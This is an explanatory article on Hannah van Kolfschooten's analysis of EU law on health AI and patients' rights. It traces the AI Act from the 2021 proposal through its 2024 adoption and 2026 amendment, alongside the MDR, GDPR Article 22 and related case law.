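# Hannah van Kolfschooten's "EU regulation of artificial intelligence: Challenges for patients' rights"

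## The article, its question and the law it examined

Hannah van Kolfschooten's law article *EU Regulation of Artificial Intelligence: Challenges for Patients' Rights* appeared in the Common Market Law Review, a journal of European Union law, in February 2022 (volume 59, issue 1, pages 81–112). It covers health AI, meaning artificial intelligence in diagnosis, treatment, care, health administration and consumer health products, whether or not the law treats the product as a medical device. The article examines the draft Artificial Intelligence Act that the European Commission had proposed ten months before publication. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026.

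Van Kolfschooten was then a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, where she had earned master's degrees in health law and information law. She defended her thesis on the same subject in March 2025. ICT&health's *'US medical AI tools can't simply be transplanted to Europe'* (2026) describes her as a researcher at the University of Basel. She also consults on AI regulation for Health Action International, a non-profit.

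In the abstract, van Kolfschooten argues that the Commission wanted a well-functioning internal market for AI systems and paid limited attention to the risks AI poses to patients in particular. Discrimination, loss of privacy and opaque decisions are dangers of AI in any sector, but she considers them worse in healthcare, where they may threaten core patients' rights. The EU promotes the use of AI in health, but she calls it "unclear" whether the EU can also provide the protection that should come with it. She asks whether the European approach to regulating AI sufficiently protects patients' rights.

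Van Kolfschooten assesses EU law against patients' rights, using what she calls a "patients' rights lens". The plan of her doctoral project, *EU regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health*, is similar. It is to establish what patients' rights mean in the EU, examine current EU law and the limits of the EU's powers in that light, and then use case studies to draw lessons for better regulation. The choice of standard matters because someone who thinks that product law should make products safe, and leave the rest to health law, won't see a lack of patients' rights in an AI statute as a defect.

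The abstract does not give a verdict. Van Kolfschooten had been blunter in *Conspicuous by its absence* (2021), an opinion piece for the medical journal BMJ, where she wrote that the proposal failed to address the challenges specific to health and centred on companies rather than people. According to the University of Amsterdam's *The first steps in EU regulation of artificial intelligence* (2021), she made the same criticism in another article, for a Dutch health law journal, but still considered the draft a step forward.

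### Patients' rights and where the law contains them

In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, van Kolfschooten (2024) defines patients' rights as human rights specific to healthcare. She centres them on the relationship between patient and health professional and derives them from human dignity. In her view, patients need special protection because people who need care are vulnerable and depend on those who give it.

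Europe has no single list of patients' rights. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights*, compiled one from three non-binding declarations. She found fourteen core rights that all EU member states recognise, though each state interprets them differently. The table gives her five categories of rights, with some of the legal sources she names.

| Category | Core rights | Some legal sources |
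|---|---|---|
| Access to healthcare | Available, accessible, acceptable care of good quality; non-discrimination | EU Charter, Art. 35; European Convention on Human Rights, Art. 14; Oviedo Convention, Art. 3 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | Privacy; medical confidentiality; protection of medical data | EU Charter, Arts. 7 and 8; European Convention, Art. 8; Oviedo Convention, Art. 10(1) |
| Information | Information on one's health; information on treatment options; the right not to know | European Convention, Art. 8; Oviedo Convention, Arts. 5(2) and 10 |
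| Autonomy | Informed consent; physical integrity; mental integrity | EU Charter, Art. 3; European Convention, Arts. 3 and 8; Oviedo Convention, Art. 5 |
| Effective remedy | Information after treatment; access to complaint systems; compensation for harm | European Convention, Arts. 6 and 8; Oviedo Convention, Arts. 23 and 24 |

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is part of EU law and binds the EU's institutions, but it binds member states only when they implement EU law. Its article on healthcare gives people a right to preventive care and medical treatment, but only "under the conditions established by national laws and practices".

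The other two treaties come from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation to which all EU member states belong. The European Convention on Human Rights has no article on patients, so much of their protection under it comes from court rulings on private life and on inhuman treatment. The Oviedo Convention of 1997, formally the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, is far more specific. It requires informed consent to medical interventions and gives people the right to know, or not to know, the information recorded about their health. But several EU member states, including Germany, have not ratified it.

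In practice, patients rely mostly on national law, which legislators often wrote without AI in mind. *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence in health*, a study of ten countries, gives the example of Sweden's Patient Law. It entitles patients to information about a proposed treatment, but it is unclear how far this right applies when the treatment involves an AI-enabled device.

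### The Europeanisation argument

Van Kolfschooten writes in the article's abstract that she "theorises the Europeanisation of health AI". Europeanisation is the process by which EU law comes to influence matters that states once settled for themselves. Her central contrast is that the EU promotes health AI through the Digital Single Market, its policy of removing national barriers to digital trade and services, but may be unable to protect patients to the same degree. She set out the legal reasoning for such a contrast at length in a later paper, *Towards an EU Charter*, which the steps below follow.

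The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and Article 168 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives it little power over healthcare. Member states define their own health policy and organise and deliver care. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Care* (Wójcik, 2022) also starts from this division. The EU can mostly only support the states, but Article 168 does allow it to set high standards of quality and safety for medicines and medical devices.

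Article 114 of the same treaty gives the EU much broader power. It allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market, where AI software for reading scans is sold like any other product. In its *Tobacco Advertising* judgment of 2000, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a market measure may protect health as a side effect, but that the EU may not use other treaty articles to pass a law whose only objective is health protection. EU health law therefore often comes about as a by-product of market law, a point that van Kolfschooten takes from the legal scholar Anniek de Ruijter, one of her thesis supervisors. The AI Act fits this pattern. According to the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act's legal bases are Article 114 and Article 16, which concerns privacy and personal data.

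Van Kolfschooten therefore concludes that by setting the conditions for AI systems to enter the market, the EU determines which of their risks patients will face. But the rights patients could use in response are mainly a matter of national law. Harmonisation also limits what member states can do about these risks, because they generally cannot keep out a product that meets the AI Act's requirements or add requirements of their own that obstruct the market.

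The strength of this last step is debatable. States keep their laws on consent, confidentiality and medical negligence, which bind doctors whether or not they use AI tools. As van Kolfschooten acknowledges, states may also restrict trade to protect health if they can justify it. But they can't easily insist on a different product, such as one whose output a doctor could explain to a patient.

The EU may well have the power to do more, too. The treaties require a high level of health protection in all EU policies, including market legislation, although van Kolfschooten thinks it would be difficult in practice to get a law struck down on that ground. The EU's 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare already gives patients rights to information on treatment options and to a complaints procedure. Van Kolfschooten later named Articles 16, 19, 114 and 168 as possible bases for an EU instrument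 on patients' rights. The gap she describes is therefore probably due at least as much to legislators' choices as to limits in the treaties, though *Tobacco Advertising* leaves doubt about how far a market law could go if patients' rights were its main content.

### The 2021 proposal

The Commission released its draft on 21 April 2021, and Hendricks-Sturrup (2021) reported the release within days in *Top Health Considerations in the European Commission's 'Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence'*. Until then the EU had relied on non-binding texts, such as its 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services* describes the change as a shift from soft law to legislation. The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and wrote one set of rules for all sectors. Fundamental rights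 were part of the stated purpose from the start. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) counts 17 fundamental rights in the adopted text that the draft had already mentioned.

The strictness of the rules rose with the risk, in four tiers:

- **Prohibited practices**, such as the social scoring of citizens by public authorities.
- **High-risk systems**, which had to meet requirements on matters such as data governance, transparency and accuracy before they could enter the market.
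- **Systems with transparency duties only**, such as chatbots, whose users had to know that they were dealing with a machine.
- **Everything else**, with no new obligations.

An AI system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. First, it could be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needed a conformity assessment by an outside body under existing EU law. This assessment checks that a product meets its legal requirements. Many medical devices fall into this group. Second, the system could have a use on a list that covered areas such as critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement. Healthcare as such was not a listed area, and the title of van Kolfschooten's BMJ piece refers to this absence.

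Van Kolfschooten wrote that all devices under the EU's medical device rules would count as high-risk. That is too broad, since the draft law left out devices that needed no outside assessment. This also weakens her objection that companies could assess their own conformity. They could for many listed uses, but a medical device counted as high-risk only if an outside body already had to assess it.

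The draft law placed most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and lighter duties on a hospital that bought the system. It treated patients mainly as people for others to keep safe, and van Kolfschooten objected that it gave those affected by AI no means to defend themselves.

### What the medical device and data protection rules cover

Two older EU laws already applied to much of health AI. The first, the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 (MDR), covers devices, including software, that their manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)* (van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot, 2024) lists these purposes as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease, injury or disability. The MDR sorts devices into risk classes. Manufacturers of most devices in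 class I, the lowest, assess for themselves whether the devices comply, while an independent body takes part in assessing devices in class IIa and above. A companion regulation sets similar rules for tests on samples such as blood.

Whether an app is a medical device under the MDR depends on what its maker intends it to do. Suppose two companies sell apps with the same algorithm, one to diagnose depression and one to help people keep track of their mood. The first app is a medical device, and the second may well not be. *From Bench to Bedside* raises the concern that a company can avoid oversight by labelling its product as general "wellness". In the BMJ piece, van Kolfschooten listed medication-tracking apps, hospital administrative systems and AI-powered pregnancy apps as examples of AI that falls outside the MDR. She thought the Commission had wrongly assumed that the MDR covered all AI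 in health. Her general point is sound, though a particular app of these kinds could still fall under the MDR if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

Even where the MDR applies, it regulates the manufacturer and the safety of the device. It doesn't settle whether a doctor must tell a patient that software helped with the diagnosis, or whether the patient may refuse its use.

The second law is the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, or GDPR, which governs the processing of personal data in every sector. It treats health data as especially sensitive and forbids processing them unless an exception applies. The patient's explicit consent is one exception and providing care is another, so a hospital doesn't always need consent. People can demand access to their data, complain to a supervisory authority and claim compensation.

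Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a rule on medical AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. But Article 22 may not apply when a doctor takes advice from an AI system and then decides, because the decision is no longer solely automated. The Court of Justice first interpreted this provision in December 2023, after van Kolfschooten's paper came out, in a case about credit scoring.

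The GDPR also doesn't address much of what can go wrong with health AI, because it governs the handling of personal data. A hospital might process every record lawfully and still use a model that misreads scans from a group of patients underrepresented in its training data. Van Kolfschooten valued the GDPR for giving individuals extensive rights over their own information, and in the BMJ piece she asked for enforceable rights of that kind for people affected by AI.

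## How health AI can affect privacy, equality and autonomy

The case for special protection depends on whether AI harms patients in ways that existing law fails to address. The Law Centre for Health and Life at the University of Amsterdam says that AI puts patients' rights to medical privacy, self-determination and equal access to healthcare at serious risk. Van Kolfschooten wrote in her BMJ piece that such risks are greater in healthcare because patients depend on doctors who know more than they do, and because the field deals with the human body and with life and death.

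### Privacy

Developers train machine learning systems on large collections of records and usually get better results with more of them, so they have a reason to collect as much patient data as they can. In *A health-conformant reading* (2024), her article for the Medical Law Review, van Kolfschooten writes that software developers and data storage companies are entering a relationship that used to involve a patient and a care team, and that each new holder of the record makes it harder for the patient to control what happens to it. In *Wie beschermt de patiënt bij AI-gestuurde zorg?* (2025), an article for Dutch radiologists in MemoRad, she writes that hospitals face growing pressure to share data with commercial parties.

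Van Kolfschooten's examples include insulin pumps. An ordinary automated pump relies on what the patient enters about food and exercise. An AI version would combine sensor readings with data from a fitness tracker, the phone's location and the patient's hand gestures. Over time, these data would form a detailed profile of how the patient lives. A company could use the profile to influence what the patient buys, and poor security could expose it to advertisers or the police.

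A patient who refuses to share data may have to give up adequate treatment, whereas someone who dislikes how a shopping app uses data can delete the app. Medical confidentiality may not protect the patient's privacy either, because an exception lets professionals in a treatment team share information without telling the patient. Van Kolfschooten thinks this exception may also cover AI tools.

The GDPR addresses much of this. Organisations must collect data for specified purposes, may not reuse them for incompatible ones, and must limit themselves to the data they need. These principles are hard to reconcile with a technology that improves with more data. But the GDPR also allows organisations to process health data without patients' consent to provide care, for certain public interests and for scientific research.

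The right to consent also gives patients less under the GDPR than under health law. A doctor who asks for consent to treatment has to discuss the alternatives, but a patient who withholds consent under the GDPR has no claim to a different treatment. Van Kolfschooten doubts that consent to data processing protects patients much in practice, given the imbalance of power and the amount of information they would have to absorb.

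The EU may soon loosen these rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed GDPR amendments, separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the proposal would confirm that developers may rely on their "legitimate interest" to process personal data for AI. It would also tolerate residual sensitive data, which can include health data, in training sets. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data but make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). At that point, they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

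According to Fiorentini (2026) in *Stretching Constitutional Boundaries*, the European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 expands on the GDPR's rights of access and portability for electronic health data and adds rights to opt out. A patient can, for example, send a record to a doctor in another member state. The Regulation also opens health data to "secondary use", such as research and innovation, and developers of diagnostic AI could be among the users. It therefore gives patients more control over their records but also allows more people to work with them, and opting out helps only patients who know about this right and use it.

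### Equality

Clinical trials often exclude older people. If a developer trains a diagnostic tool on trial data, the tool may miss diseases that look different in old age. Older patients then get worse care, and their poorer outcomes seem to confirm the stereotypes that kept them out of the trials. Van Kolfschooten (2023) named *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* after this loop. She distinguishes technical bias, which enters through the data or the model, from contextual bias, which comes from how people use the tool.

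| Stage | How bias enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data (technical) | The records are outdated, contain errors or leave out a group | In 2015, 24.5% of people aged 65–74 in the EU looked for health information online; in 2022 about 36% did. A model trained on the older data would underestimate them |
| Modelling (technical) | The developer chooses a poor stand-in for what matters, or tests the model on the wrong patients | A model treats age as a sign of how willing a patient is to have breast cancer surgery |
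| Application (contextual) | Doctors or hospitals use the product in a way that disadvantages a group | A doctor doesn't offer an app to an older patient, assuming that the patient won't understand it |

In healthcare, a biased prediction can lead to a missed cancer. A model may also work worst for the patients who need care most, such as older people, who are the main users of healthcare.

In a 2024 *Radiology* study that van Kolfschooten describes in MemoRad, Nguyen and colleagues tested an AI algorithm for breast cancer screening on negative scans from nearly 5,000 women, so any cancer it flagged was a false alarm. False alarms were more likely for Black women and for women aged 71 to 80 than for white middle-aged women. Women with dense breasts also had more of them. This is good evidence of unequal performance, but a study of negative scans can't show whether the algorithm also misses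 more cancers in these groups, which would be more dangerous. It also doesn't show how many of the false alarms a radiologist would have dismissed.

Doctors also have biases. Van Kolfschooten cites studies in which health professionals were less likely to recommend breast cancer surgery, the standard treatment, to older patients than to otherwise identical younger ones. Wójcik points out that developers can build corrections for bias into an algorithm, and that AI could fill gaps in doctors' knowledge of conditions specific to minorities. Care with AI should therefore be compared with care without it. But a biased product can affect more patients than one biased doctor, because it can repeat the same error in every hospital that buys it.

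#### What the equality directives cover

According to Wójcik, only two EU equality directives apply to patients. Directive 2000/43 prohibits discrimination based on race or ethnic origin, and Directive 2004/113 prohibits discrimination based on sex. In healthcare, neither covers age, disability, religion or sexual orientation. If a hospital used the algorithm from the screening study, a Black woman might have a claim under the first directive, but a white woman of 75 could not base a claim on her age, nor could a woman with dense breasts base one on breast density alone. The EU Charter prohibits age discrimination, but only within the scope of EU law. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive that would prohibit age discrimination outside employment, and van Kolfschooten still described it as a proposal in 2023.

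Even patients whom the directives protect have difficulty proving discrimination. They must present evidence that suggests discrimination before the hospital has to show that it did not discriminate. But each patient sees only their own result, and a difference in error rates appears only across many patients. An older Black woman has an additional problem because neither directive defines or explicitly prohibits discrimination on several grounds at once, and it can be hard to find a group with which a court could compare her.

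Algorithms can also disadvantage a group without using the protected characteristic. Wójcik gives the example of software that predicted which patients would miss appointments. Its predictions led to overbooking for people of colour, because past absences were linked to poverty and poverty to race. The Court of Justice has been inconsistent about whether a proxy counts as the protected characteristic. It treated pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination in *Dekker*, but in *Jyske Finans* it refused to treat a person's country of origin as ethnic origin. Both directives also prohibit indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, so Wójcik goes too far in concluding that discrimination by proxy escapes the legal framework. However, the patient would still have to discover the pattern.

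#### Bias under the MDR

The MDR treats bias as a problem of product performance. Van Kolfschooten accepts that its clinical evaluation could reveal some biases, but she finds the requirements too general. They distinguish adults from children and infants but don't require separate results for different adult age groups. Manufacturers also don't have to disclose the "ground truth", the supposedly correct answers they test a device against. If the radiologists who labelled the test images were biased, a device can score well by reproducing their biases.

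Little of the evidence becomes public. The MDR requires a published summary of safety and performance only for implantable devices and those in class III, the highest risk class, so for most AI devices a doctor can't look up in the EU's public database how well the product works for a patient of 75. The independent bodies that assess devices have little guidance on testing for bias, so each decides how to do it, and manufacturers may look for a lenient body.

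Van Kolfschooten complains more broadly that the MDR, like the data-quality duties in the draft AI Act, neglects contextual bias. This is less persuasive as a criticism of product law, which can require tests on older patients but can't easily stop a doctor from assuming that an 80-year-old won't cope with an app. Professional rules and national health law are better suited to preventing that.

### Autonomy and informed consent

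Before treatment, a doctor has to explain the benefits, risks and alternatives so that the patient can agree or refuse. Opaque AI can undermine this. The patient may not know that the doctor used AI, because it is unclear whether doctors must disclose its use at every step. A doctor who does disclose it may be unable to explain the result. Van Kolfschooten gives the example of precision medicine, where a system may match a cancer patient to a drug using thousands of variables. Some tools highlight the parts of a scan that influenced the output, but this doesn't necessarily show why those parts matter.

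Patients normally make up for their lack of medical knowledge by relying on their doctor's. When an AI system is opaque, the doctor may lack the relevant knowledge too.

Opacity doesn't always make consent invalid, however. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, and patients can still give valid consent if they know the likely benefits and risks. Similarly, patients may find a tool's error rate among people like them more useful than an explanation of how it works. If so, the lack of published results broken down by age or ethnicity may be a bigger obstacle to informed consent than the tool's opacity.

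Patients can also refuse an intervention on the ground of physical integrity, but this doesn't give them a right to have a human decide or to be treated without AI. Van Kolfschooten therefore looked to Article 22 of the GDPR for something close to a right to refuse automated medical decisions.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 has three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted them in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

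A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't explain the score without knowing how it was calculated.

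Van Kolfschooten applies the same conditions to medicine. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability score. She therefore thinks the term could also cover an AI system's advice on whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial, even if a doctor makes the final selection.

The "solely" condition is harder to satisfy. On a literal reading, any human involvement would take a decision outside Article 22. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, requires the involvement to be meaningful, which means the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A system that sorts scans into positive and negative and shows a doctor only the borderline ones would probably meet the condition for the scans no doctor sees. Van Kolfschooten thinks it is uncertain whether a tool that only advises a doctor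 would meet it. SCHUFA doesn't settle this question, because nobody disputed that the agency produced its scores automatically.

The condition about effects is easier to meet in medicine. A cancer diagnosis significantly affects a person, whether it is right or wrong. But if a doctor uses the tool's output to make a decision, its effect on the patient depends on how much weight the doctor gives it. In SCHUFA, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A 2023 analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog stressed that the ruling rested on this factual finding.

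If a decision meets all three conditions, the law prohibits it in principle, even if the patient never objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the patient's explicit consent. When the contract or consent exception applies, the patient can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

### The "health-conformant" reading

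Van Kolfschooten proposes interpreting Article 22 of the GDPR in light of the ethical values behind patients' rights. Her interpretation would attach conditions and safeguards to automated medical decisions rather than impose a general ban. Developers could build some of these into the product. For instance, an AI insulin system could record why it gave each dose and let the patient ask for more information. She sees a practical advantage in using the GDPR because patients can turn to data protection authorities and the data protection officers in healthcare institutions.

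Van Kolfschooten acknowledges that human intervention has limits. It comes at the end of the process, when a surgical robot or an insulin pump may already have done harm. The person who intervenes may also not be much help. She cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists at every level of experience were prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output too readily. In another study, by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians struggled to recognise biased models even when the software provided image-based explanations. Patients, meanwhile, may never learn that a decision was automated.

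In 2024, van Kolfschooten was concerned that the courts had not clarified what explanation the GDPR requires. This concern has become less serious since the CJEU's ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) discusses. A phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people refused in this way are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Patients could also rely on this ruling, but only if Article 22 covers the decision about them.

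#### A doctor who routinely follows the AI

Suppose a dermatologist uses a tool that labels skin lesions benign or malignant, and almost always adopts its label. The label could count as a decision under SCHUFA, and it has a significant effect, because a patient whose lesion is labelled benign may receive no further tests. So a patient could argue that the dermatologist is in the same position as the bank in that case.

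But a doctor can often agree with the tool without relying on it, because a good dermatologist and an accurate tool will reach the same answer most of the time. Better evidence would be what the doctor does when the tool is wrong, or how often the doctor changes an initial opinion after seeing the label. Article 22 should apply if the dermatologist approves labels without looking at the lesion, since the doctor then has no meaningful role, but it probably doesn't apply if the dermatologist examines every lesion and usually agrees with the tool. Van Kolfschooten likewise expects the answer to vary from case to case, which makes the right hard to use for a patient who can't observe how the doctor works.

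The comparison with the bank is also imperfect. In SCHUFA, one organisation calculated the score and another used it, and the CJEU wanted to stop them from using that split to avoid responsibility. A hospital that runs the tool and employs the doctor is already responsible for both. A gap in protection is then less of a concern, although it remains one if only the manufacturer knows how the tool works.

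The most serious problem with a broad reading is that it would trigger Article 22(4), which allows automated decisions based on health data only if the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The GDPR's general exception for providing care is not enough. If the dermatologist's routine counts as automated decision-making, the hospital would need explicit consent from each patient or a specific legal basis. An unconscious patient in an emergency department can't consent to an AI reading of a brain scan. For other patients, the hospital would probably add another consent form, a safeguard that van Kolfschooten herself considers weak. The broad reading could thus obstruct useful tools without giving patients much real choice.

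She could reply that Article 22 lets member states authorise such tools in the public interest and set safeguards suited to medicine, such as a second reading by a doctor on request. But patients' protection would then depend on national legislators again, and she turned to the GDPR because national health laws did not give patients this right.

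## The gaps she found in the proposal, tested against the adopted Act

The abstract of *EU Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the 2021 proposal only in general terms. Van Kolfschooten was more specific in her BMJ piece of July 2021, where she asked legislators to add healthcare to the list of high-risk areas and give enforceable rights to people affected by AI. The Act of June 2024 partly meets both requests, but mainly for AI that helps decide who gets care and how soon. It does much less for patients whose doctors use AI to diagnose or treat them.

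### Which health AI counts as high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to AI systems classified as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 26, hospitals that use high-risk systems must follow the instructions, monitor how the systems work, assign competent staff to oversee them, and report serious incidents.

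For products regulated by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, Article 6(1) keeps the 2021 proposal's test of whether the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

This makes the MDR's risk classes decisive, and for software the class depends mostly on Rule 11. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is class IIa or IIb. All other software is class I.

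In a 2024 Health Policy article, van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot write that devices count as high-risk from class IIa upward. A tool that reads scans or recommends a drug will therefore almost always be high-risk.

Tools that hospitals make for their own use may be an exception. Under certain conditions, the MDR exempts such devices from outside assessment, so Article 6(1) doesn't seem to apply to them. The hospital would then have the Act's provider duties only if the tool had a use listed in Annex III.

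#### The health uses in Annex III

Annex III lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the product is a medical device. The adopted list still has no separate area for healthcare, but it covers more health uses than the draft did.

The 2021 list included two uses that affected healthcare. One was AI with which public authorities decide who is eligible for public benefits and services. The other was AI for dispatching emergency services, including medical aid. Hendricks-Sturrup described the draft as also covering the triage of patients, but the listed use was dispatch. The legislators then made four additions:

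- They specified that public services include healthcare services.
- They added risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.
- They extended the entry on dispatch to the evaluation and classification of emergency calls.
- They added triage systems for emergency patients.

The adopted Act also gives providers an exception that the draft lacked. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A triage tool is unlikely to qualify, since the exception never covers systems that profile people, and ranking patients by their health data is probably profiling.

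Van Kolfschooten's objection to self-assessment also still applies to these uses, because the provider of a triage tool that isn't a medical device checks its own compliance.

#### What is still outside

Most of the examples in the BMJ piece remain outside the high-risk category under the adopted Act. A medication tracker or pregnancy app is not high-risk if it has no medical purpose, and its provider mainly has to disclose any chatbot in it. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot say this lower tier also includes mood-monitoring apps, personalised diet advice and sensors that detect when care home residents wander. They worry that the lack of oversight will let ineffective and harmful products spread.

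The maker's stated purpose can still affect whether an app counts as a medical device. The MDR includes products for controlling or supporting conception, so an app sold for contraception is a device, while one that gives general advice during pregnancy may not be.

The Act now partly covers administrative software. It imposes almost no duties for systems that schedule appointments, but its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for a healthcare service.

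The BMJ piece did not discuss general-purpose AI, for which the Commission's draft had no specific rules. The adopted Act requires developers of large language models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. According to van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's table of obligations, a hospital that uses such a model to take clinical notes has hardly any duties of its own.

### What patients can claim

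The adopted Act gives individuals two rights that the 2021 proposal lacked, the right to complain and the right to an explanation. It also places two duties on deployers that could benefit patients directly. Even so, *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, an article in the Medical Law Review, finds that the Act emphasises obligations rather than new rights.

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market. This right covers every kind of health AI, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must tell complainants the outcome, and they can go to court if it doesn't deal with their complaint.

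Article 86 gives people the right to have the deployer explain what role an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot conclude that it excludes AI medical devices. It does exclude most of them, but a triage tool can be both a medical device and a listed system, and patients assessed with it should then have the right.

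Article 26(11) has the same limit. Deployers must tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but only if Annex III lists the system.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and what they will do if it occurs. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot point out that nothing clearly requires deployers to judge whether the risks are acceptable. The duty applies to public bodies and to private entities that provide public services. Whether a private clinic provides a public service may vary between member states. Insurers that use AI to price health cover must always do the assessment.

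But the duty is narrower than their article suggests, because Article 27 also covers only Annex III systems. Even a public hospital doesn't have to assess an ordinary AI medical device under that article.

So the Act does not require a hospital to tell a woman that AI read her mammogram or to explain the result to her, although a patient whom AI places at the back of an emergency queue can expect both. This difference doesn't reflect how serious the harm could be, since a missed cancer can be as dangerous as a long wait.

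The omission of healthcare from the areas listed in Annex III, which van Kolfschooten noticed in 2021, matters more in the adopted Act than it did in the draft. Under the draft, listing healthcare would mainly have put duties on companies, and most diagnostic AI was high-risk anyway. Under the adopted Act, listing it would also have given patients a right to be informed and to get an explanation. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the existing areas, so a separate area for healthcare would need new legislation.

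Article 22 of the GDPR and national rules on informed consent may fill part of this gap, but neither clearly covers a doctor who takes advice from an AI tool.

#### Her verdict on the adopted Act

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot call the Act a significant step and welcome its quality and safety requirements, especially those on data for AI medical devices. They mainly object that a law for all sectors leaves too much about healthcare unclear. Van Oirschot and van Kolfschooten (2024), in *Fact Sheet Unpacking the AI Act*, had already observed that the Act aims to protect health but doesn't define the term. They also fear that the exemption for scientific research could leave patients in clinical trials less protected.

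They recommend using guidelines, codes of conduct and standards to define the key concepts and to extend the fundamental rights impact assessment to all uses in healthcare. Guidelines could clarify which private clinics Article 27 binds, but they could not extend the assessment to medical devices, because the article's text excludes them.

Van Kolfschooten's view had not softened by June 2025, judging by the title of a one-page letter she co-wrote to the BMJ. The letter, *Why the EU AI Act falls short on preserving what matters* (Gross, van Kolfschooten and Beck, 2025), replied to an article on AI in medicine by Mehta and Johansen.

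### The 2026 amendment

Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to the recitals, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

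The postponement includes Articles 26 and 27, so it delays hospitals' duties as well as companies'. The amendment didn't change Articles 85 and 86, which have applied since 2 August 2026. These two articles probably have little practical effect on high-risk systems so far, because the classification rules and most of the duties that someone could infringe don't apply yet.

The high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. In 2029, a hospital could buy an AI system that reads mammograms and doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements, provided that the model was on the market before August 2028 and its design hasn't changed significantly since. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities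 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, but it is unclear whether every public hospital counts as a public authority.

Medical devices stay under the Act, but the Commission can limit duties that overlap with the MDR. It may do so only where the MDR gives equivalent or better protection and overall protection doesn't fall. This power covers product requirements and most provider duties, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

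The amendment also softens the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. This matters in medicine because clinicians can rely too heavily on AI output (automation bias). For high-risk systems, Article 26 will still require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but only from the new dates.

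One change, the new Article 4a, could help patients by allowing deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could use it to check whether an AI system that reads mammograms raises more false alarms for Black women, but the article does not require hospitals to check. The legislators also amended Article 27 to let deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments, but did not extend the article's assessment duty to medical devices.

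### Three tools under the three texts

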